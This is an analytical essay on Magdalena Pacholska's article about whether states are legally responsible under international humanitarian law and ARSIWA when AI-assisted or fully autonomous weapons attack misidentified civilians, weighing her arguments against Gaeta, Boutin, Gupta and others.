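# Magdalena Pacholska on Military AI, the Principle of Distinction and State Responsibility

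## The article's question and the law it applies

In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022), the legal scholar Magdalena Pacholska asks when a state is legally responsible for mistaken attacks on civilians by armed forces that use artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that AI raises no unique problem for the law of state responsibility, the part of international law that determines when a state is responsible for a wrong. She does find a gap that predates AI, because lawyers have never settled how the law of war treats an honest mistake about a target.

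The *Israel Law Review* published the article online on 13 December 2022 and in print in March 2023 (volume 56, issue 1, pages 3 to 23). Pacholska was then an EU-funded Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellow at the University of Amsterdam's Asser Institute, an international law centre in The Hague. According to the Asser Institute (2022), she had previously spent two years as a legal adviser to the General Command of Poland's armed forces. CORDIS's *Implementing International Responsibility for AI in Military Practice*, the EU's public record of her project, suggests that she still held the same view when the fellowship ended in August 2024. Lawyers are still asking the question, and Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a humanitarian journal, published a legal analysis of which state is accountable, for what and to whom, when an AI application selects a target and civilians die.

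### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a situation in which someone does a wrong, or a machine causes one, and nobody can fairly answer for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow carried the idea over to weapons three years later, as Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, recounts. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

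Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. He stipulated that the machine made no targeting error, had full knowledge of the situation and had reasons for what it did. He then asked who should stand trial. The more autonomous the machine is, the less its acts trace back to the people who programmed it or the officer who sent it, so blaming either of them looks unfair. Sparrow doubted that anyone could hold the machine itself responsible. He also thought that a war is just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, and he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

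The main legal version of the argument is Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a joint report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. A crime requires both a criminal act and a criminal state of mind. A weapon could perform the act, such as firing on civilians, but it could not have the intent. The person who deployed it would be directly responsible only if they meant to commit a crime with it. That leaves command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors liable when they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles to applying it here. The machine has no intent, so it commits no crime for which the commander could be liable. The commander may have had no warning of what it would do. Nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it. A commander who is formally in charge of the weapon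 may have no effective control over it.

All of this concerns individuals, and mostly war crimes. The academic work has the same focus. In *Introduction*, Gaeta and Bo present the results of a four-year project on who should bear criminal responsibility for autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), which Pacholska cites as an example of the debate, is about the state of mind that a war crime requires. Courts have had no chance to test any of this, because as of May 2025 nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system, according to Bo (2025) in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*.

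State responsibility had received little attention. Human Rights Watch briefly acknowledged that one could assign responsibility to the state using the weapon "relatively easily", then returned to individuals. Pacholska quotes that remark as an assertion without supporting argument. Other writers had asserted the opposite, that a fully autonomous machine's conduct counts as the state's only if the state has direct and effective control over it. She names one colleague as a rare exception, and Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* also calls the subject "relatively underexplored". Diplomats were starting to address it, and in July 2022 the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts, including any that involve these weapons. Pacholska set out to show how state responsibility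 would work in a concrete case.

Shifting the question from individuals to states removes many of the obstacles, because a state's responsibility does not generally depend on what any individual had in mind. This doesn't refute Human Rights Watch, though. The aim of *Mind the Gap* was to deter and punish wrongdoers, and a state can accept responsibility without punishing anyone. Pacholska concedes that some military AI may cause conceptual problems for individual responsibility. Her claim that the gap is not where most commentators put it is therefore about states, and it leaves much of the older debate unresolved.

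Pacholska treats individual and state responsibility as complementary and takes no side on which is preferable. She deals with what she calls a "vanilla" violation of the law of war, a phrase borrowed from the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, and leaves aside the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. She also does not discuss a state's duty to review a new weapon before fielding it, or cases in which a state bears responsibility in connection with the conduct of other actors, such as an ally. Leaving out weapons review leaves a gap, because if a weapon misidentifies people due to a design flaw, the state's most obvious failure may have come years before the attack. Pacholska notes that an overlooked design failure can in some conditions make the state responsible under that separate duty.

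### Distinction, precautions and the two kinds of rule

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties fight armed conflicts and whom they must protect. Its central principle is distinction, which requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the hostilities. Distinction is the first rule in the *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, whose rules bind states through their general practice, whether or not they have signed a given treaty. It also appears in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

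The principle of distinction governs whom an attacker may target. A separate rule, proportionality, covers civilians killed because they were near a military target. It forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Proportionality does not arise in Pacholska's case because the civilians are themselves the target.

Besides distinction, the law imposes a duty to take precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must take feasible steps to spare civilians. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A commander with ten minutes and a drone overhead can check more than one with thirty seconds at night. In practice, an attack that breaches one duty usually breaches the other. Pacholska suspects this is why so few lawyers have asked about attacks that seem to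 breach only distinction, where the attacker checked everything that could be checked and still hit civilians.

Distinction and precautions are primary rules, which set out what states must or must not do. Secondary rules determine when a state is responsible for breaking a primary rule, and what follows if it is. The standard statement of the secondary rules is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually shortened to ARSIWA, by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law. ARSIWA is not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard it as reflecting customary law. Bodansky and Crook explain in *Introduction and Overview* that the UN General Assembly commended the articles to governments in December 2001 and left their future adoption open.

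Article 2 contains the test on which Pacholska's argument runs. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when two conditions hold:

- **Attribution:** the conduct, whether an act or a failure to act, counts in law as the state's own.
- **Breach:** the conduct violates an international obligation of that state.

Suppose an artillery unit of a state's armed forces shells a market. The armed forces are an organ of the state, so the shelling is the state's conduct. But the state has committed a wrongful act only if the shelling also violated IHL or another of the state's obligations, no matter how many people died.

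Neither condition mentions fault. The International Law Commission's commentary on article 2 says that whether responsibility requires a further element, such as damage to another state, depends on the primary obligation in question. It treats intention the same way. If the primary rule contains no mental element, only the state's act matters. Whether a commander's beliefs are relevant therefore depends on the primary rules of IHL. A good part of Pacholska's case depends on whether the principle of distinction forbids attacking civilians at all or only attacking them on purpose.

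### What it means for a weapon to "select" a target

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and Pacholska distinguishes two kinds. An autonomous weapon system (AWS), in her usage, is an existing kind of weapon that, once activated by a human, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A fully autonomous weapon system (FAWS) is a hypothetical lethal system, based on machine learning, that could change its own rules of operation beyond a framework fixed in advance. She adds, following the French government's position, that nobody could call off its attack once it had begun. No such weapon existed when she wrote, and she reports that many military experts think the idea pure fantasy, but she includes it because the fear of it persists.

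Other writers define these labels differently. Human Rights Watch calls a weapon fully autonomous if it selects and engages targets without meaningful human control, a much weaker requirement than Pacholska's, which is that the system can rewrite its own rules. Oimann sorts systems by whether a human is "in the loop" and picks the targets, "on the loop" and able to intervene, or out of the loop. She mentions the Kargu-2, a drone that classifies objects by machine learning and that, according to a UN panel, may have hunted retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to an operator. Many people would call such a drone fully autonomous, but by Pacholska's definitions it would still be an AWS unless it could also alter the rules it was operating under.

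Pacholska's definition of an autonomous weapon system contains the word "select", which in military usage means analysing and evaluating possible targets. Engagement is the attack itself. She thinks legal scholars often misread "select" to mean that the weapon chooses its victims freely and that humans no longer take part in the decision. Existing systems select targets by automatic target recognition, a technique dating from the 1970s. Sensors detect an object's emissions (sound, heat, radar or radio signals), its shape and height, or its trajectory and behaviour. Software then compares those readings with a library of patterns that humans have defined in advance, and the system "selects" a target when a reading matches a pattern.

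Close-in weapon systems are the standard example. The American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper protect ships against incoming threats, and Israel's Iron Dome does a similar job for an area on land. Threats may arrive too fast and in too large a number for a human crew to handle, so the system identifies them and calculates the best moment to fire. A Phalanx selects the particular missile it shoots down, but people decided beforehand what kind of target it should fire at.

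Bo makes a related point about AI decision-support systems, software that analyses data or proposes targets to the humans who decide on an attack. Until the moment of firing, these systems can work much like an autonomous weapon, by matching sensor inputs against target profiles. The difference is that a person decides whether to attack after a decision-support system finds a match.

Pacholska's correction is sound within limits, but it applies better to missiles than to people. An incoming missile has a speed and a heat signature, and almost anything that matches them is a lawful target. "Combatant" and "civilian taking a direct part in hostilities" are legal categories that no sensor can measure, so whoever writes the library has to use stand-ins such as a weapon in the hand or a refusal to stop. Humans can therefore define the class of targets with complete precision and still include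 civilians in it.

### The villagers at the base

Pacholska builds her imagined case on that difficulty. State Alpha is fighting an armed group, Beta, on foreign territory. Another state has effective control over Beta, which makes the conflict international. Alpha runs a military base near the front line, guarded by a close-in weapon system that, unlike a Phalanx, can act against people as well as objects. Pacholska says any work on such systems is classified, so she has to presume the details, but the idea isn't far-fetched. Oimann describes two South Korean sentry guns, the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II, that can detect and track people and could in theory fire without an operator. The maker of the Super aEgis II has said that all its customers require an operator to enter a password first.

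Alpha has programmed its system to treat people as threats based on three criteria: carrying a weapon, being inside a defined perimeter around the base, and showing signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings or keeping off the roads. The system excludes friendly forces, which it can recognise by features such as allied uniforms.

One evening Beta attacks a village a few kilometres away. Many villagers flee, carrying machetes to protect themselves against the fighters pursuing them. After dark they come towards the base through the fields, and the system identifies them as a potential target. An Alpha commander orders the perimeter defence measures, including lights and audio warnings, but the villagers keep coming.

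Nothing has malfunctioned at this point. A machete is a weapon, and the people did avoid the road by crossing fields and did walk on despite a warning. These are all used as signs of hostility, but the people are frightened civilians who are taking no part in the fighting, and they may well hope to find safety at the base.

Pacholska then splits the story into two variants. In Variant I the commander asks human sentries for visual confirmation. They confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander, relying on the system's suggestion, authorises fire. In Variant II the weapon is fully autonomous and fires on the villagers without needing separate confirmation. Pacholska doesn't say that the weapon has rewritten any of its rules, so the visible difference is the missing human check. The villagers are the direct object of the attack in both variants, yet she finds a breach of IHL in Variant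 II and none in Variant I, provided that the commander in Variant I had no other feasible precaution to take.

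## A commander approves an attack on misidentified civilians

In Variant I, the commander fires on the villagers after the sentries back up the system's alert. Pacholska concludes that Alpha is not responsible, because she thinks an attack on civilians that results from an honest and reasonable mistake of fact does not breach the principle of distinction. She also assumes that there was no breach of precaution, so the question of attribution does not arise.

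She calls her view of distinction only "defensible", though her whole conclusion depends on it. The view relies on a definition she takes from Milanovic, in which the attacker takes all feasible measures to verify the target and sincerely believes it is lawful, but it later turns out to be civilian. A careless attacker cannot use this defence, because carelessness breaches the duty of precaution whatever distinction requires. The dispute therefore matters only when the attacker took all feasible precautions.

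Whether Alpha broke IHL matters a great deal to the villagers' families. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, write that a state that has broken IHL owes compensation, restitution where possible, and an acknowledgement of the wrong with some expression of regret. If Alpha broke no rule, it may still choose to pay the families, but they have no claim under IHL.

Pacholska adds that it is legally irrelevant whether the error came from an advanced AI system or from the sentries, because her test concerns what the commander believed and checked.

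### Does the ban cover mistakes?

The argument that the attack breached the principle of distinction starts from the text of Additional Protocol I. Article 48 requires the parties to direct their operations only against military objectives, and article 51(2) says that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Neither article mentions what the attacker knew or wanted. By contrast, article 85(3), which lists grave breaches of the Protocol, covers attacks on civilians only when they are committed "wilfully". Some lawyers infer that the drafters could have included a mental element in the basic rule and chose not to. On this objective reading, Alpha breached the rule because the villagers it attacked were civilians.

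The inference is sound, but it shows only that a breach of the basic rule requires less than the crime does. Its supporters need it to show that a breach requires no fault at all, and a breach that doesn't require wilfulness could still require some lack of care.

Milanovic and Sangeeta Shah argued for the subjective reading in a 2021 brief to the European Court of Human Rights. In their view, nobody can "direct" an attack against civilians without intending to in some degree, and an attacker whose mistake was honest and reasonable may lack that intent. Pacholska agrees with them.

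The commander in Variant I meant to fire on these people but was wrong about who they were, so it matters whether the required intent must cover their civilian status. Gaeta (2024) points out in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that the International Criminal Court's definition of the war crime has one element for directing an attack and another for the civilian status of its object. If "directed" already meant "aimed at civilians", the second element would make little sense. The crime also requires intent as to the victims' status, but that requirement does not come from the word "directed". If the same is true of the ordinary ban, the commander did direct an attack against civilians, and any excuse has to come from elsewhere in the law.

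### The authorities for a mental element

Pacholska describes the support for her position as modest. Her most important authority is paragraph 74 of the Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* of December 2005 on the Western and Eastern Fronts of the two countries' war. The Commission's view matters because international bodies very rarely have a mandate to decide whether a state is responsible for breaching IHL. The Commission accepted that shelling had damaged civilian property in Ethiopia, but saw no evidence of "an intention by Eritrea to target Ethiopian civilians or other unlawful conduct". Pacholska takes this as a clear holding that distinction includes a subjective element.

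The passage does not easily support so strong a conclusion. The Commission found no unlawful conduct of any kind, so it did not need to say whether an unintended attack on civilians could be unlawful. It introduced deliberate targeting and indiscriminate attacks with "such as", which makes them examples of unlawful acts rather than a complete list. The paragraph also did not concern mistaken identity. A shell that lands on a house may have been meant for soldiers nearby, in which case the gunner misidentified nobody.

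The Claims Commission also limited itself to serious violations, which it described as usually "frequent or pervasive", and looked for clear and convincing evidence. A single honest mistake by a commander would probably not have met those standards, whether or not such a mistake is unlawful. The award is compatible with Pacholska's reading but does not settle the point.

An earlier decision, the Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* (2004) on the Central Front, comes closer to Pacholska's problem. It concerned an Eritrean air raid on the airfield at Mekele, in which two of the four sorties dropped cluster munitions on a civilian neighbourhood instead. Nasu, in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, recounts that the Commission declined to find deliberate targeting. It could not establish the cause, which might have been a computer programming error or inaccurate targeting data.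 It nevertheless found "a lack of essential care", which Eritrea compounded by failing to act to prevent a repetition. A tribunal can therefore fault a state for bombing civilians unintentionally, even when the cause may lie in software. But the Commission based its finding on poor care, and Pacholska assumes in Variant I that there was none.

The other ruling Pacholska cites is from the British High Court, which heard a challenge to arms exports to Saudi Arabia in 2017 and wrote that distinction "prohibits intentional attacks against civilians". Everyone accepts that it does, so the remark would support her position only if the judges had meant that distinction prohibits nothing else. Pacholska concedes that the remark was arguably unnecessary to the decision. The Court of Appeal later explained that the core dispute was over whether a "serious violation" of IHL means the same as a war crime.

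Of the three states Pacholska cites, New Zealand comes closest to stating her rule. Under its military manual, a commander's decision will not be unlawful if a place honestly believed to be a military objective later turns out to be civilian. Israel, in a 2009 paper on its operation in Gaza, called a commander's intent "critical" in reviewing distinction, but a factor can be critical to a review without being an element of the rule. The US Law of War Manual requires commanders to decide in good faith on the information available at the time, but this doesn't settle how the law should classify a decision that proves wrong. She also relies on the apparent absence of contrary practice, but most states have not addressed the question. Three states' positions and general silence from the others are weak evidence of a customary rule.

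The "Rendulic rule" comes from the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic at Nuremberg. He had devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he believed Soviet forces were pursuing him. They did not follow to the extent he expected, so the destruction was unnecessary. The tribunal acquitted him on this part of the charge, judging the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. Nasu, who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, regards this as the central standard for any outside review of military decisions. In his account, the law of targeting imposes duties about how to decide and does not require specific outcomes.

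But Rendulic's case was criminal, and Pacholska admits she is assuming the rule also applies outside criminal law. The case also concerned military necessity, which is inherently a matter of judgement. So are "feasible" precautions and "expected" civilian harm, which a reviewer can only assess from the commander's point of view. The ban on making civilians the object of attack contains no word like these. Nasu's view of targeting law as a whole may still be right, but Rendulic's acquittal doesn't show that it holds for this rule.

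Finally, Pacholska cites the maxim that nobody is bound to do the impossible, which European courts have used in cases unrelated to armed conflict. The commander in her scenario could not have known that the group were villagers, but could have held fire, so obeying the ban was literally possible. A better, practical version of the argument is that an army that held fire whenever any uncertainty remained could not fight, and IHL is written on the assumption that armies will fight. That is a reason for states to want an exception for honest and reasonable mistakes, and perhaps a reason to read one into the rule, but it does not prove that states have agreed to one.

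### Kunduz and condolence payments

Milanovic also noted that when states kill civilians by mistake, they often pay compensation *ex gratia*, meaning as a favour and without admitting legal responsibility. He took this as a sign that states do not regard honest and reasonable mistakes as violations. Pacholska agrees with his conclusion but rightly calls this argument "feeble". States pay in the same way after obvious violations, so one cannot tell from the form of the payment whether an attack was lawful.

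Her example is Kunduz, Afghanistan, where in October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and killed 42 staff and patients. The attackers had mistaken the hospital for a government intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had taken over. The US military made condolence payments. According to Hathaway and Khan, it disciplined sixteen service members but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital.

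Kunduz is also a problem for the subjective reading. Pacholska cites the US investigation as an example of the common view that an unintended attack breaches distinction as well as precaution if the attackers failed to take feasible precautions. But if distinction forbids only intentional attacks on civilians, neither a careful nor a careless mistake should breach it. Someone who sincerely mistakes a hospital for a headquarters does not intend to attack a hospital, however little they checked.

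Pacholska's authorities therefore don't quite match her conclusion. The tests in the High Court's sentence and the New Zealand manual depend on intention or honest belief, and neither mentions whether the belief was reasonable. Her test requires reasonableness, and she finds a breach of distinction in Variant II because verification was inadequate. Her rule is closer to a duty of care than to a requirement of intent. It is more attractive because it doesn't reward an army for looking less carefully, but the sources she quotes support it less directly.

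A Dutch civil case fits this duty of care better. Dutch forces bombed a walled residential compound, a *quala*, during the 2007 battle of Chora in Afghanistan. In November 2022 the court in The Hague found the bombing indiscriminate because there was too little information for a reasonable commander to classify the compound as a military objective. Nasu criticises the court for shifting the burden of proof onto the military. Whether or not that criticism is right, the court considered what a reasonable commander could have concluded, not only what the actual commander intended.

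### The case for holding the state responsible anyway

Gaeta rejects the exception because, in her view, honest and reasonable mistakes do not affect whether an attacker has violated the ban on attacking civilians. She and Bo gave their reasons in the introduction to a journal issue that included an article by Abhimanyu Jain, who defends the exception based on his reading of international practice. Gaeta and Bo say that, on the conventional approach, the ban is an obligation of result, so the state must achieve the outcome and not merely try. The text of the ban contains express exceptions, such as for civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, but none for mistakes. They argue that interpreters should not add others, because the purpose of the rules is to protect the victims of war as far as possible. They also note that ARSIWA does not list "error" among the circumstances that excuse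 an otherwise wrongful act.

The point about ARSIWA is weaker than it looks. The circumstances it lists excuse conduct that would otherwise breach an obligation, whereas Pacholska claims that no breach occurs. The list shows that a mistake does not excuse a state that has breached the primary rule, but it does not show whether an honest mistake breaches that rule. The arguments from text and purpose do bear on that question, and she has no full answer to them. Responsibility also does not have to mean blame. On Gaeta's reading, Alpha would owe the families reparation even if the commander were innocent of any crime.

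Hathaway and Khan, a Yale law professor and an investigative reporter, raise a different difficulty. They argue that some recurring failures in US air strikes were the predictable result of a system that does little to learn from its mistakes. They examined more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, which Khan had obtained by suing the Defense Department. The military had judged more than 200 of the reports credible. The failures they found included misidentified targets and civilians whom nobody had detected.

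Their legal argument mainly concerns recklessness and a state's duty to correct a system that keeps failing. They describe Milanovic's distinction between reasonable and unreasonable mistakes sympathetically and remark that his test may be stricter than a recklessness standard, so they do not simply side with Gaeta. The records come from one military's air campaigns and cannot show how many errors were reasonable in Pacholska's sense. But the records show why it is risky to judge each attack alone, because an officer may do everything feasible with the tools at hand even though the state has known for years that those tools mislead people.

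### MH17 and the right to life

The brief by Milanovic and Shah concerned Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. In July 2014 a missile fired from separatist-held territory in eastern Ukraine brought down the airliner, killing all 298 people on board. In November 2022 a Dutch criminal court convicted three men of murder in their absence. The court thought the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but held that they still intended to shoot down that plane and kill the people in it. The commander in Variant I also intends to kill the people targeted, but the Dutch court applied the domestic law of murder, not the principle of distinction.

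In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for violating the right to life of those on board. That right comes from human rights law, which is separate from IHL and binds states in peace as well as war. In January 2020 Iran shot down a Ukrainian passenger plane over Tehran, killing 176 people. IHL did not apply because Iran was not in an armed conflict with any of the countries involved. Milanovic concluded that Iran had still violated the victims' human rights, because its mistake, even if honest, was unreasonable.

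A finding that a state violated the right to life does not by itself settle whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches distinction. MH17 would also be a poor test of that question. Hathaway and Khan suggest that the mistake may have been honest but was not reasonable, because the crew could easily have determined that the plane was not a military transport. On those facts, the attack breached the duty of precaution, so there is no need to decide whether an attacker who checked everything would still breach distinction.

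### Changing one fact at a time

Pacholska does not vary the facts of Variant I. The results below are inferences from her test and not conclusions she draws.

Suppose first that the sentries report that the group might be farmers. Under Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. Pacholska notes that rules of engagement usually set this presumption aside when a threat is immediate and the intent looks hostile. The United Kingdom applies it only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and does not let it override the duty to protect the troops. Whether the commander may fire therefore depends on how much time there is. If the group is still several hundred metres away, the commander can wait, send someone for a closer look or try another warning, so firing at once would breach both precaution and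 distinction. If people are already climbing the fence, Pacholska's test might still excuse the order.

This also raises a doubt about the original version, in which Pacholska assumes for the sake of analysis that nothing more was feasible. People on foot with machetes move slowly and cannot hurt a sentry from across a field, so a real tribunal would want to know why the commander could not wait another minute.

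Now suppose that the sentries are confident, but four in ten of the groups the sensor flags at night turn out to be civilians. A commander who knows this cannot reasonably rely on the alert without confirmation from another source. Sentries may provide that confirmation if they have their own view of the field, but they add much less if they are looking at the system's own camera image after it has labelled the group a threat. The origin of an error may be legally irrelevant, as Pacholska holds, but the known reliability of the source is relevant because it affects what a reasonable person would believe.

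The case is harder if Alpha's procurement office knows about the fault but the commander does not. Pacholska tests the commander's conduct, which may have been reasonable. Alpha would then escape responsibility for breaching distinction because it failed to pass on a warning. It might still be responsible for that failure under the duty to take precautions, as the Mekele decision suggests, or under the separate duty to review weapons. She considers neither possibility in her analysis of Variant I.

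Finally, suppose that no sentry is available. The law requires only feasible precautions, and the commander cannot order a check by absent sentries. If fighting elsewhere has drawn them away and the group is about to reach the base, the commander may have only the alert and the ignored warnings, and there could still be no breach under Pacholska's test. That reasoning is much harder to accept if Alpha left the post empty to save money because it trusted the machine, since a state could then lower its legal duty by removing the people who would have carried it out. To avoid that result, a court would have to judge feasibility from the time Alpha planned the base's defences, not only from when the villagers appeared.

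## A fully autonomous weapon fires on civilians

In Variant II, the fully autonomous weapon identifies the villagers as a threat and fires without approval from the sentries or anyone else. Pacholska finds that this attack breached both the duty of precaution and the principle of distinction, because nobody verified the target although it was feasible to do so.

She then argues that the breach is Alpha's, even though no human chose to shoot. IHL places its duties on those who "plan or decide upon the attack", and she does not count a weapon among them. The wrongful conduct was the commander's decision to use such a weapon. Under article 4 of ARSIWA, that decision is Alpha's own conduct because the commander belongs to an organ of the state. Under article 7, this holds even if the commander exceeded their authority or disobeyed instructions. Nobody has to prove that the commander was culpable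 or that the decision caused the deaths.

Pacholska supports this with Tim McFarland and Jai Galliott's argument that people cannot meet their obligations under the principle of distinction if they cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets. It is hard to see how a commander could foresee what a weapon that can rewrite its own rules will do a few kilometres from a village. Her reasoning comes close to a ban on these weapons wherever civilians might appear, although she doesn't say so.

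It would not ban them everywhere. In *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, Sari argues that if operators confine drones to a fixed zone and have made sure it contains no civilians, they have already made the distinction and the drones don't need to. Alpha's commander could not have said that the fields around the base were free of civilians.

Fault may still matter to whether there was a breach, as it does on Pacholska's reading of the principle of distinction. Causation matters later, for reparation, because article 31 of ARSIWA requires a state to repair the injury its wrongful act caused.

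### Does a human have to cause the harm?

Boutin, who works at Pacholska's former institute, takes a different view of causation. She argues that attribution relies on a causal link between what a human did, or failed to do, and the breach, so she looks for that human in four situations.

If a soldier uses object-recognition software as a visual aid and can also see the scene directly, attribution rests on the soldier's own conduct. The operator of an air defence system in automatic mode has little time to intervene and little awareness of the situation, so Boutin considers the power to abort meaningless and looks instead to the military or political decision-makers who deployed the system and set its limits. When software suggests targets, the operator formally accepts or rejects each suggestion but may be unable to assess it. Attribution can then rest on either the operator's conduct or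 the decision to adopt the software, depending on how much control the operator really had.

Finally, Boutin imagines a future machine that people regard as an independent and perhaps sentient entity, and that could evolve beyond human control. Its link to human conduct might be too weak for attribution. But she suggests that a state could still be responsible under article 8 of ARSIWA, because the machine itself might count as acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. She dislikes this solution because it implies that machines have a degree of subjectivity, and she would rather preserve the role of humans. She concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states.

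Rohit Gupta wrongly writes in *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Boutin "absolves the state" when a fully autonomous system goes beyond its mandate. The weapon in Variant II also looks more like the air defence system Boutin describes than her independent machine, because people installed it to guard a base and it fires by itself once active. If so, she and Pacholska agree that the decision to deploy it makes Alpha responsible.

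Gaeta rejects Boutin's causal requirement. She argues that weapons are tools, however sophisticated, and that soldiers who attack with an autonomous weapon carry out the attack themselves. Because the armed forces are an organ of the state, the attack is the state's act, including any part the soldiers did not intend. Gaeta relies on Roberto Ago, whose reports to the International Law Commission shaped the attribution rules. Ago described attribution as a legal operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. On Gaeta's account, conduct is attributable to the state if the people involved were performing a state function. She adds that Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

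Gaeta also finds Boutin's position inconsistent. She argues that if the decision to deploy an air defence system is a sufficient link to what the system later does, so is the decision to deploy a more independent machine. She worries that a state could otherwise disown an attack by claiming that its software did something nobody could predict or explain. She calls doubts about attribution in such cases "a dangerous intellectual exercise".

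Gaeta's reading of what the rules require is stronger than Boutin's. Boutin has some support in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a draft of ARSIWA with commentaries, which describes it as crucial that an event is "sufficiently connected" to conduct attributable to the state. This requires some connection, but less than proof of causation. The connection is obvious for a weapon that soldiers activated at their own base the same evening. It would be less obvious for a machine that had spent years altering itself with no human involvement, which is closer to what Boutin had in mind. Gaeta describes Boutin's final situation as a weapon that can operate without any possibility of intervention, which makes their disagreement look wider than it is.

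### Pacholska's proposal for future law

Pacholska thinks existing law already makes Alpha responsible, but she is uneasy about how it reaches that result. She writes that as long as the state's responsibility depends on wrongful conduct by the commander, the commander would have to face disciplinary or even criminal charges. She gives the example of a commander who uses a complex weapon that has passed its legal review, in a situation similar in all relevant respects to those in which the military tested it. If the weapon malfunctions, sending the commander before a military court seems unfair to her.

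She therefore asks whether a state could be directly responsible for its weapons. International law has no general rule on a state's responsibility for its objects, only special rules such as the one in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes states liable for damage caused by objects they launch. She proposes reading article 4 of ARSIWA as if it referred to "organs or agents", and counting fully autonomous weapons as agents. The weapon's conduct would then be Alpha's conduct, and nobody would have to identify a human wrongdoer.

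Pacholska describes the idea as entirely *de lege ferenda*, a proposal for what the law should become, and limits it strictly to state responsibility. Calling the weapon an "agent" would not make it a subject of international law or a moral agent, and she insists that machines can never be held accountable. Many legal systems make owners strictly liable for damage their animals cause, without giving the animals legal duties, and she mentions these rules as a possible model for further research.

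Her proposal has a technical advantage over Boutin's use of article 8. A machine that can change its own rules is likely to exceed its instructions eventually. Boutin suggests that article 7 could cover this, but Gaeta points out that article 7 applies only to conduct attributable under articles 4 to 6. Pacholska places the weapon under article 4, so article 7 would apply and Alpha could not escape responsibility by showing that the weapon had exceeded its instructions.

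### Do her sources support it?

Gupta objects that Pacholska and others who would treat AI systems as organs or agents show only that nothing prohibits the idea and that it would be useful. He argues that they still need a basis in the law of responsibility, and he suspects they would have to find it outside ARSIWA, which is written around human beings.

One reply is that a proposal for new law doesn't need a basis in existing law. But Pacholska also makes a claim about how to interpret existing law. She says that a "careful reading" of ARSIWA and its commentaries indicates that these weapons could be construed as agents, and she offers materials to support this. Gupta does not go through those materials, so this section does.

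She starts with the commentaries, where the International Law Commission often writes "organs or agents" without defining "agent", though it uses the word for people. For example, she cites paragraph 3 of the commentary on article 2, which says that a breach may depend on the "intention or knowledge" of a state's organs or agents. That makes sense only if agents have minds. Paragraph 5 traces every act of a state back to something that people, alone or in groups, did or failed to do. Pacholska cites this sentence too, and accepts that on a plain reading only human conduct can currently be attributed to a state.

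The early awards add little. Seven of them, all from 1901, concerned claims by Italians living in Peru and repeated that a state is responsible for violations "committed by its agents", but the cases did not raise the question of whether an agent could be an object.

Pacholska's best source is the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion on *Reparation for Injuries*, which gave "agent" a deliberately liberal meaning, ending with "any person through whom it acts". She admits that the court was thinking of humans, but sees nothing in the definition that would prevent its application to objects. The word "person" is an obvious difficulty for that reading. She also says that the court confirmed the United Nations' responsibility for the conduct of its agents, but the opinion was about whether the organisation could bring claims when its agents were harmed. The International Law Commission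 cites it for that point, and cites a different opinion, from 1999, on responsibility for what agents do. Pacholska can answer that the Commission reused the 1949 definition in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations, so the definition now applies to responsibility for agents' conduct, but those articles do not govern states.

She also invokes Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect the conventions and ensure respect for them in all circumstances. This is a reason to want states to answer for their weapons, but the article doesn't specify whose conduct counts as the state's. Boutin uses it more naturally, to derive a duty to design and train military AI in line with IHL and to refrain from adopting systems that cannot comply. A state that ignores this duty commits its own wrong before any weapon is fired.

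Gupta is therefore right about the legal basis, though he overstates in suggesting that Pacholska offers none. Her materials allow for the idea but do not establish it.

Gupta's own alternative has a different weakness. He would hold Alpha responsible for failing to prevent the harm, based on states' duties to protect human rights and to prevent activities under their control from harming other states. These are duties of due diligence, and he concedes that a state might plead that it made its best efforts or could not have foreseen what the system would do. In the case that troubles Pacholska, the state has reviewed and tested the weapon and can make that plea, so the villagers' families would probably get nothing.

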